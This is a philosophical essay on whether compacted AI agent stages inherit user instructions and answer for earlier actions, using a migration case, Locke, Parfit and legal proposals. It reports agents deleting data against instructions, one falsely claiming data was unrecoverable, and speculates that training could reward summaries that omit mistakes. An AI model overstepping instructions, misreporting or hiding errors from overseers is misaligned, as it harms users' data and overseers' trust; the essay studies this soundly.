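Suppose Anna promises her neighbor that she will water his plants on Friday, and then forgets. She has broken her promise. Forgetting may partly excuse her, but only the neighbor can release her from the promise. Now suppose a surgeon tells the day nurse that a patient must not eat before an operation, and the day nurse goes home without telling the night nurse, who brings the patient breakfast. The night nurse has done what the surgeon forbade, but she hasn't disobeyed him, because the order never reached her.

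Anna is the person who made the promise, but the night nurse is not the person who received the order. Whether stage 2 is more like Anna or the nurse seems to depend on whether it is the same agent as stage 1. According to the chain reply, it can be the same agent without remembering the instruction, as long as other links hold, and the line about the backup folder might be one of those links. Stage 2 would then be in Anna's position, bound by a request that is not in its context. If summaries are only reports and each stage is a new agent, stage 2 is in the nurse's position.

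Anna could have written herself a note, and stage 1 could have saved the rule to a file. That is one reply to the worry that it is unfair to hold stage 2 to a rule it had no way of knowing. If the agent's own model writes the summary and leaves out the rule, it is like Anna throwing away her own note. If a separate compactor writes the summary, it is like someone else throwing the note away, which gives Anna a much better excuse. Either way, the plants go without water and she has not kept her promise.

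The comparison with Anna assumes that the agent can make promises and have obligations, which present agents may be unable to do. But part of the question can be answered without settling that, or whether the stages are one agent. The surgeon meant the order for whoever looked after the patient that night, and the hospital failed to carry it out even though the night nurse disobeyed nobody. The client likewise meant her request for whatever was working on her server, and she probably had no idea that the work came in stages. Deleting the logs violated her instruction in the same way that erasing a protected file violates a user's instruction to a backup program. The violations Chen identified are of this kind, because he identified them by their effects, such as an email to an outside address.

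Stage 2 therefore violated the instruction but did not disobey it, because an agent can disobey only an instruction that has reached it. The instruction did reach the agent in the 13 inbox sessions where the user had just restated the rule. The memory chain is relevant to a further charge, that stage 2 broke its own agreement to ask first. Stage 2 can have broken that agreement only if it is the same agent that made it.

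### Whether a pinned instruction is inherited

A harness can protect a constraint by pinning it, which means placing it in every new context without relying on the compactor. Chen's version reinserts the rule word for word after each compaction. It used about 47 tokens and reduced violations to 0% in all seven models. In a separate test with three models, agents with a pinned rule still completed 99% of the actions the rule allowed, compared with 90% when the rule was only in the full history. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message and add any constraints to a running list. The harness attached this list to the summary, and 90% to 95% of the constraints survived.

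The effect of compaction also depends on where a rule first appears. When Chen put a policy in the system message, which the harness kept intact, compaction did not increase violations, but it increased them by 50 points when the same policy was given as a user's instruction. Operators usually write the system message and users usually write in the chat, so users' rules are at greater risk.

Whether a later stage inherits a pinned rule depends on how the rule came to be pinned. If an operator wrote it into the fixed prompt before the work began, it binds each stage because each receives it directly, just as a notice on a hospital ward binds the night nurse because she can read it herself. Like the rest of the fixed prompt, the rule doesn't link the stages to one another.

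A rule that the harness copies from the conversation is different, since stage 2 has it only because the client stated it to stage 1. But the harness would have copied her words even if stage 1 had refused or ignored them. So stage 2 receives the client's instruction, not stage 1's intention to follow it, as if the surgeon's order had gone straight onto the patient's chart.

The rule that Yue's agent said it had written into MEMORY.md comes closest to inheritance. If a later stage waits for approval because of that entry, it is acting on an earlier stage's own decision, which is roughly what Parfit's connection requires. However, any other agent that loads the file will act on the same decision, even one that has never opened Yue's mail. As with quasi-memory, several agents can have the same intention, so having it isn't enough to show which of them formed it.

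Pinning doesn't depend on identity, which helps the client because a replacement agent would follow the pinned rule just as well. But a pinned rule can stay in place after she withdraws it. Suppose she tells stage 1 that it may delete the logs after all, but the harness has pinned only her original request. Stage 2 will then ask for permission she has already given. To prevent this, the harness must also record when she withdraws a rule, which requires some way to judge whether a later message does so.

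## Whether an agent answers for actions it no longer remembers

Stage 3 of the migration finishes copying the tables and reports that the job is done. The client then asks what happened to her backups. Stage 1 deleted them, but the last summary doesn't mention this, and in this version of the case the agent has no archive to search. Stage 3 tells her that it did not delete any backups, and it isn't lying, because nothing in its context suggests that it did.

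She might reply that it did delete them, and that it is responsible. Whether she is right depends on what she means by "responsible".

### Four questions about responsibility

When a dog bites a postman, we know whose bite it was, but we don't think the dog deserves blame, because it can't understand why biting is wrong. The owner still has to explain how the dog got out and pay for the torn trousers. In some places, a court can make her pay even if she was careful. The example separates four questions:

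- Whose action was it?
- Who, if anyone, deserves blame for it?
- Who has to explain it and put things right?
- Who is legally liable?

Only blame requires the one who acted to be a moral agent, someone who can understand and act on moral reasons. The other questions can arise about a dog or a machine, though its owner may be the one who has to explain and pay.

Present AI agents are probably not moral agents. *Against Coercion* classifies current reasoning models as "emergent agents" and reserves free intentional action for future systems with stable personalities and continuity over time. If that is right, stage 1 cannot deserve blame for the deletion, let alone stage 3. The discussion of blame below therefore assumes an agent that can deserve it.

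### Locke and the drunkard

In his chapter *Of Identity and Diversity*, Locke called "person" a "forensic term", which we use to assign actions and their merit. He thought a person is accountable for whatever he is conscious of having done, however long ago. But if a man could never become conscious of a deed, Locke saw no difference between punishing him for it and creating him to be miserable. He compared punishing the waking Socrates for thoughts only the sleeping Socrates was conscious of to punishing one twin for what the other did because they look alike.

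On this theory, the deletion is not stage 3's own action, and blaming stage 3 for it would be unjust. Locke also restricted the word "person" to beings capable of happiness and misery. Shutting down or retraining an agent that feels nothing would not be punishment in Locke's sense.

Locke knew that courts do not follow his rule. They punish a man for what he did while drunk or sleepwalking, even if he never remembers it. Locke thought they were justified, because a court can prove what the man did, but he can't prove that he doesn't remember it. On Judgment Day, Locke thought, when everyone's secrets are known, nobody will have to answer for something he knows nothing of. Loque (2022), in *John Locke e a Identidade Pessoal*, finds an impasse here, because if a court can't establish that the defendant is the person who committed the crime, it is hard to see how the punishment can be just.

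An agent's forgetting is often easier to prove than a drunkard's. The deployer (the business that put the agent to work) can usually read everything that stage 3 received and confirm that none of it mentioned the folder. The model's weights hold no memory of the folder either. Locke's reason for punishing the drunkard, that his forgetting can't be proved, would then not apply to stage 3. It would apply again if the compactor's output were encrypted, as OpenAI's is, because the deployer would have only the agent's report that it had forgotten.

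### Whether stage 3 did it

For Reid, memory is only evidence of what someone did, so if stage 3 is the same agent as stage 1, its denial is an honest mistake. His account of identity cannot settle whether the two stages are the same agent, because it relies on an immaterial substance without parts. But his point about evidence still applies, so the gap in stage 3's memory is no reason to think that someone else deleted the folder.

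The chain view gives a more definite answer. If summaries can supply links, and the links at both boundaries are strong enough, stage 3 is the same agent as stage 1 and did everything stage 1 did. The client can truthfully tell it, "You deleted my backups." If summaries are only reports, stage 3 is a new agent that took over an unfinished job, and it did not delete the backups.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* gives a reason to doubt that a chain is enough for responsibility. A brain tumor slowly turns Johann, an immoral man, into a very different man, Sebastian. Because the change is gradual, the two are psychologically continuous, yet we would probably deny that Sebastian owns Johann's misdeeds. An agent might be in Sebastian's position after twenty compactions if each stage was strongly connected to the one before but nothing remained from the first.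 Stage 3 of the migration is less like Sebastian because it has the same job and character as stage 1.

The same entry describes the opposite case, in which a brain injury abruptly changes someone's mind. An action from before the injury may still be hers if it came from a central part of her character that survived. Stage 1 may have deleted the folder because its model tends to remove whatever blocks a task. That tendency is in the weights, so stage 3 has it too. But so does every other session running on the same model, and none of them deleted this client's backups. The tendency is more a reason to complain to the model's developer than to blame stage 3.

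Parfit thought that weaker psychological connections to the person who committed a crime could reduce what someone deserves for it. In the simple model with 100 separate items, stage 3 would keep 64 of stage 1's items on average, so it might deserve somewhat less blame than stage 1 for what stage 1 did, though Parfit offered no formula of this kind. In the migration, almost nothing from stage 1 reached stage 3, so stage 3 would deserve little or no blame.

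Parfit's view and Locke's can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose stage 3 remembered nearly everything stage 1 had done except the deletion. On Locke's view, stage 3 would not answer for the deletion at all, while on Parfit's it would still deserve most of the blame because of all its other connections to stage 1.

Parfit also took seriously a more radical position, which he called the Extreme Claim. On this view, if identity consists only in such connections, with no further fact behind them, then the concerns we base on identity have no foundation. Applied to desert, it would mean that no person or agent deserves punishment for the past. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought the claim was defensible, but so was rejecting it.

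### Responsibility without identity

All of these views assume that someone can answer for an action only if he performed it. The philosopher David Shoemaker (not Sydney Shoemaker, who introduced quasi-memory) questions this. In *Personal Identity and Practical Concerns* (2007), he argued that responsibility, compensation and concern for one's own future may each relate to identity in a different way.

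His encyclopedia entry describes a bank robber who divides into two people after the robbery. Both seem to remember it, and both still intend to spend the money. Neither can be identical with the robber, but it would be strange if he could escape all responsibility by dividing. One solution is to say that two people were present all along and shared a body during the robbery. The entry develops another, on which responsibility doesn't require identity, only that the robbery be someone's *own* action, and two people can both own one action.

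Agents can divide much more easily than bank robbers can. Suppose the harness had started two agents from stage 1's summary, one to copy the tables and one to test the copies. Under the rule that identity does not survive branching, neither would be identical with stage 1. No remaining agent would then own the deletion if ownership requires identity, but both might own it if ownership does not.

Jeff Sebo's *Time Slice Agency and Moral Responsibility* (2015) goes further and argues that we can be morally responsible for actions we did not perform, even if each agent lasts only a few seconds. The obvious examples are parents who answer for their children and accomplices who answer for a thief. Shoemaker's entry gives an easy reply, that the parent really answers for poor supervision and the accomplice for the help he gave. In the same way, stage 3 could answer for its own omissions even if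 another agent performed the deletion. For example, it might have noticed that the disk held no backups and not said so.

In *Can Views on Personal Identity Be Neutral about Ethics?*, Gurba (2023) rejects this separation of identity from ethics, arguing against Shoemaker and Eric Olson that any account of our identity over time has ethical implications.

Putting things right depends least on who did what. Adams (2014), in *No Fault Responsibility for Outcomes*, holds that people can be responsible for a bad outcome without being at fault, mainly because it is often right to risk an outcome that it would be wrong to choose. A business may have acted reasonably in letting an agent delete files on a full disk and still owe the client her data. Stage 3 can help recover the files whether or not it deleted them, just as a plumber can repair a leak that a colleague caused.

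### Changing one fact at a time

If the last summary had included the line "deleted backup folder", stage 3 could have given the client a correct answer. On Reid's view and the chain view, this would change what stage 3 knows but not whose action the deletion was. On Locke's view, the deletion would become stage 3's own if reading the line counts as being conscious of having done it. Shoemaker's entry gives a reason to doubt that it would, because even a real memory is not enough if it comes from the wrong source. If surgeons copied one person's memory of a wrong into another's brain, it would be silly to hold the second person accountable for it.

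If stage 3 denied the deletion while this line was in its context, the false denial would be a new action, and on every view that action would be stage 3's.

Suppose the summary omits the deletion, but stage 3 could search an archive that contains the original command. Locke required only that a person be able to recollect an action, and he observed that people sometimes recover memories they had lost for twenty years. If searching an archive counts as recollecting, the deletion is stage 3's own action. Even if it doesn't, stage 3 should not have denied the deletion without looking. It could have told the client that its current notes did not mention the folder and that it would check.

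Finally, suppose that a scheduled cleanup program on the client's server deleted the folder. Stage 1 noticed the extra space, and a compactor recorded this as "deleted backup folder, 40 GB freed". Stage 3 reads the line, mistakes the deletion for its own action, and apologizes for something that no stage did. Read literally, Locke's criterion attributes the deletion to stage 3 if reading the line counts as consciousness of the deed. Locke trusted God to prevent this kind of error. The other views avoid it because they require that some stage actually deleted the folder.

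The table shows whether each view makes the deletion stage 3's own or, for Parfit, how much blame stage 3 could deserve.

| View | Summary omits the deletion | Summary records it | Archive holds the command | Another program did it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locke | no | if reading counts as consciousness of the deed | if searching counts as recollecting | if reading counts, on a literal reading |
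| Reid | if stage 3 is the same agent | if stage 3 is the same agent | if stage 3 is the same agent | no |
| Chain | if every link holds | if every link holds | if every link holds | no |
| Parfit | little or none | slightly more | slightly more, if stage 3 can find it | none |
| Ownership without identity | if the action came from something stage 3 still has | the same | the same | no |

On Locke's view, a compactor can change whose action it was by adding or removing one line. On Parfit's view, the line changes only how much blame stage 3 deserves. On the chain view, the line could matter only if the link between two stages was so weak that it would hold with the line and fail without it.

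### Forgetting as an escape

If forgetting an action removes responsibility for it, an agent could escape responsibility by leaving its mistakes out of the next summary. It could do this without intending to. Training that rewards only finished tasks, as in *CompactionRL*, could favor such summaries if later stages of the agent that knew about a mistake stopped to warn the client and failed to finish.

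Forgotten actions are a serious problem for Locke's view but less so for the chain view, on which an agent is still responsible for them. However, an operator could deliberately break the chain by erasing the whole summary and restarting from the fixed prompt. Under a memory theory, the next stage would then be a new agent, not responsible for anything done before the erasure.

With people, we usually deal with this problem by looking at earlier choices. We hold a driver who was too drunk to avoid a crash responsible for it because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving. Philosophers call this *tracing*. For compaction, it means looking for whoever chose what the agent would forget and asking whether they could have foreseen the result.

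The agent itself may be responsible for the forgetting if its own model writes the summaries. In the migration, the agent forgot because of what the summary at the end of stage 2 left out. But a summary has to leave out nearly everything, so omitting one line is not necessarily a decision to hide it.

Tracing also works only if whoever we blame now made the earlier choice. The driver probably remembers ordering his first drink, so even Locke could hold him responsible for that. Stage 3 has no memory of writing the summary, and the agent that Waites tested did not recognize that compaction had occurred. If Locke is right that we answer only for what we can recollect, stage 3 answers for neither the omission nor the deletion.

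Another candidate for responsibility is the designer of the compactor, who decides what kinds of information it should keep. Anthropic's default prompt for developer-side compaction, for example, contains no instruction about deleted files. A designer can foresee that some agents will delete files and that users will ask about them later, but not which files will matter to a particular client. Deployers can also replace the default prompt.

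The deployer usually has the most control. It decides whether the agent may delete files without approval, which compactor the agent uses, how long to keep the logs and whether later stages can search them. Compaction also leaves the deployer's staff and records intact. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025) argues that presenting a product as a persistent assistant commits the provider to keeping the assistant's role, priorities and memory stable. A deployer that promised the client an assistant with a lasting memory would therefore have less excuse for the gap in the agent's memory.

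In most cases, then, the deployer is mainly responsible for the forgetting. The designer shares that responsibility if the record disappeared because of a default that the deployer could not see or change. Who answers for the deletion itself is a separate question. If the summaries had kept a perfect record, the agent at stage 3 could have told the client what happened, but her backups would still be gone.

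### Identifying the agent from logs

A log can show who performed an action even if nobody remembers it. Suppose the client's server recorded that at 2:10 p.m. the account the deployer had set up for the migration sent a command that deleted "old_bk". The harness's log contains the same command and shows that the first compaction happened at 4:30 p.m. Together, these entries show that stage 1 deleted the folder, whatever stage 3 tells the client. If the cleanup program had deleted it, the server's log would show that program's account instead.

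In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose a stricter system for agents that act on their own in the economy. An agent would hold a secret digital key and use it to issue limited permissions, called tokens, to its helpers. One helper might be allowed to read network settings but not change them, and another to spend up to $100. Every legally recognized action would carry a digital signature. Investigators could trace the signature to a token, the token to the original key, and the key to a human owner.

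The workplace chat service Slack identifies an employee by her login, without checking whether she is psychologically continuous with the person who logged in yesterday. Courts could likewise assign responsibility for an agent's actions according to who held a key and who delegated authority, without first choosing a theory of identity.

A signature shows which key authorized an action, but not who used the key. Someone may have stolen it, or two agents may have shared one account. The log also has to be stored where the agent can't edit it.

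Even a reliable log may not show why the agent acted. For example, the agent may have read a note in the folder that marked its contents as safe to delete. To decide whether stage 1 deserves blame, a reviewer would need to know what it had read and how it had reasoned, but the harness may have cleared both.

### Why an apology proves little

Suppose the summary records the deletion and stage 3 tells the client, "I'm sorry, I deleted your backups." This sounds like a confession, but stage 3 would have said the same if the line had been false. Let *D* mean that the agent deleted the folder, *S* that its context contains the line, and *A* that it apologizes. If the apology depends only on what is in the context, then for someone who already knows what the context contains,

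P(*D* | *S*, *A*) = P(*D* | *S*).

An agent's apology for an action it no longer remembers does not change the probability that the agent did it. If the agent apologizes because of a line in its record, and one such line in ten is false, the probability is 90% both before and after the apology. Similarly, if a man remembers nothing of last night's party and apologizes because a friend says he insulted the host, his apology adds no evidence beyond the friend's report.

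For a client who can't read the summary, the apology is some evidence that the summary mentions a deletion. But if she asks, "Why did you delete my backups?", the apology may only reflect her question, as may have happened with Summer Yue and her agent. Stage 3's denial in the original case is no better as evidence, because its context contained nothing about the folder and it would have denied deleting the backups whether or not it had.

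An agent can also be wrong about the consequences of something it really did. Arbel and colleagues cite a 2025 incident in which an AI coding assistant deleted a company's database, which held records of more than 1,200 executives, despite an instruction not to change anything. The assistant then falsely claimed that nobody could recover the data. A company that believed this might have given up on recovering it.

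People who apologize usually promise to do better. Stage 3 can promise never to delete a folder again without asking, but the promise may disappear at the next compaction. The deployer can make it last by changing the agent's permissions or pinning the rule.

### How the law might count agents

Lawyers also have to decide which AI agent did what. Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identification, which connects each action to a human who may be liable for it, from "thick" identification, which sorts AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals so that the law can give those units incentives of their own.

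Some legal scholars think only the thin kind matters. Arbel and colleagues quote Jack Balkin's 2015 view that the law does not hold AI agents responsible, so its key question is how to divide rights and duties among human beings. On this approach, stage 3 has no liability, whatever it remembers. American law already makes employers liable if they carelessly choose or supervise the people who act for them, and a court could apply a similar standard to the deployer.

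Arbel and colleagues think this will not be enough, because people can't monitor every decision their agents make. In their view, the law should also deter the agents themselves, which requires sanctioning the right ones. They imagine identical twins, one of whom misbehaves while the other always gets the blame. If the guilty twin does not care about her sister, punishing the sister will not deter her. But if the twins have the same goals and don't care which one achieves them, the law should treat them as one agent. Locke also used twins, but to show that punishing the wrong one is unjust.

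Their test therefore depends on shared goals. Memory matters mainly because an agent with wildly unstable memories, beliefs or goals could not pursue anything rationally. By this test, stages 1 and 3 of the migration are probably one agent, because both are trying to finish the same job. A penalty on stage 3 could even have deterred stage 1, if stage 1 wanted the job to succeed and knew about the penalty. This would work even if stage 3 did not remember the deletion.

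Unlike the memory chain, the test could count two copies of a model with the same goals as one agent even if neither remembered anything the other had done. Arbel and colleagues also say that appealing to psychological continuity does not settle how much an agent can change and still survive. They do not make liability depend on any minimum amount of memory.

*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) gives memory a larger role. It agrees with Locke that blame for the past and commitments about the future both depend on a persistent identity, but argues that a consistent AI persona is not enough to establish one. Persistence might be easier to certify in a robot that stores its long-term memory and does all its thinking on its own hardware, if that hardware does no thinking for other systems and cannot be backed up. The migrating agent would not qualify, because its model serves many other sessions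 and anyone with access can copy its summary.

*Position* (2025) sets a weaker requirement, holding that a language-model agent needs at least minimal continuity to be accountable. It suggests that an observer could in theory identify an agent with such continuity from its behavior. Stage 3 might pass this test without any memory of stage 1, because the same model and fixed prompt would make it behave in much the same way. But another client's agent with the same model and prompt might also pass.

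*Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) is about agent design, not liability, but it offers a way to tell a continuing agent from a copy. It defines continuity by an agent's lineage, its saved state and code, and its authority to act, and it treats who may authorize a successor as part of the design. Having the conversation transcript is not enough to make a system the same agent. By this standard, stage 3 could continue stage 1 if the deployer's harness started it from properly saved state, but an unauthorized copy with exactly the same memories would not. The definition concerns only how the system functions, not personhood.

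Arbel and colleagues avoid the problem of counting stages by proposing a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which people would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Any action signed with its key would legally be the company's action, and its debts and contracts would remain when the AI systems running it changed. If an A-corp had carried out the migration, the client could sue it whether or not stage 3 remembered the deletion, just as she could sue an ordinary firm after the employee who had harmed her retired.

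The A-corp is only a proposal, and it might not fully compensate the client. Arbel and colleagues favor limited liability, so the owners would normally lose no more than they had invested. If the A-corp couldn't pay for the backups, the client would have to persuade a court to hold the owners personally liable, for example because they had never given the company enough money to cover the harm it might cause.
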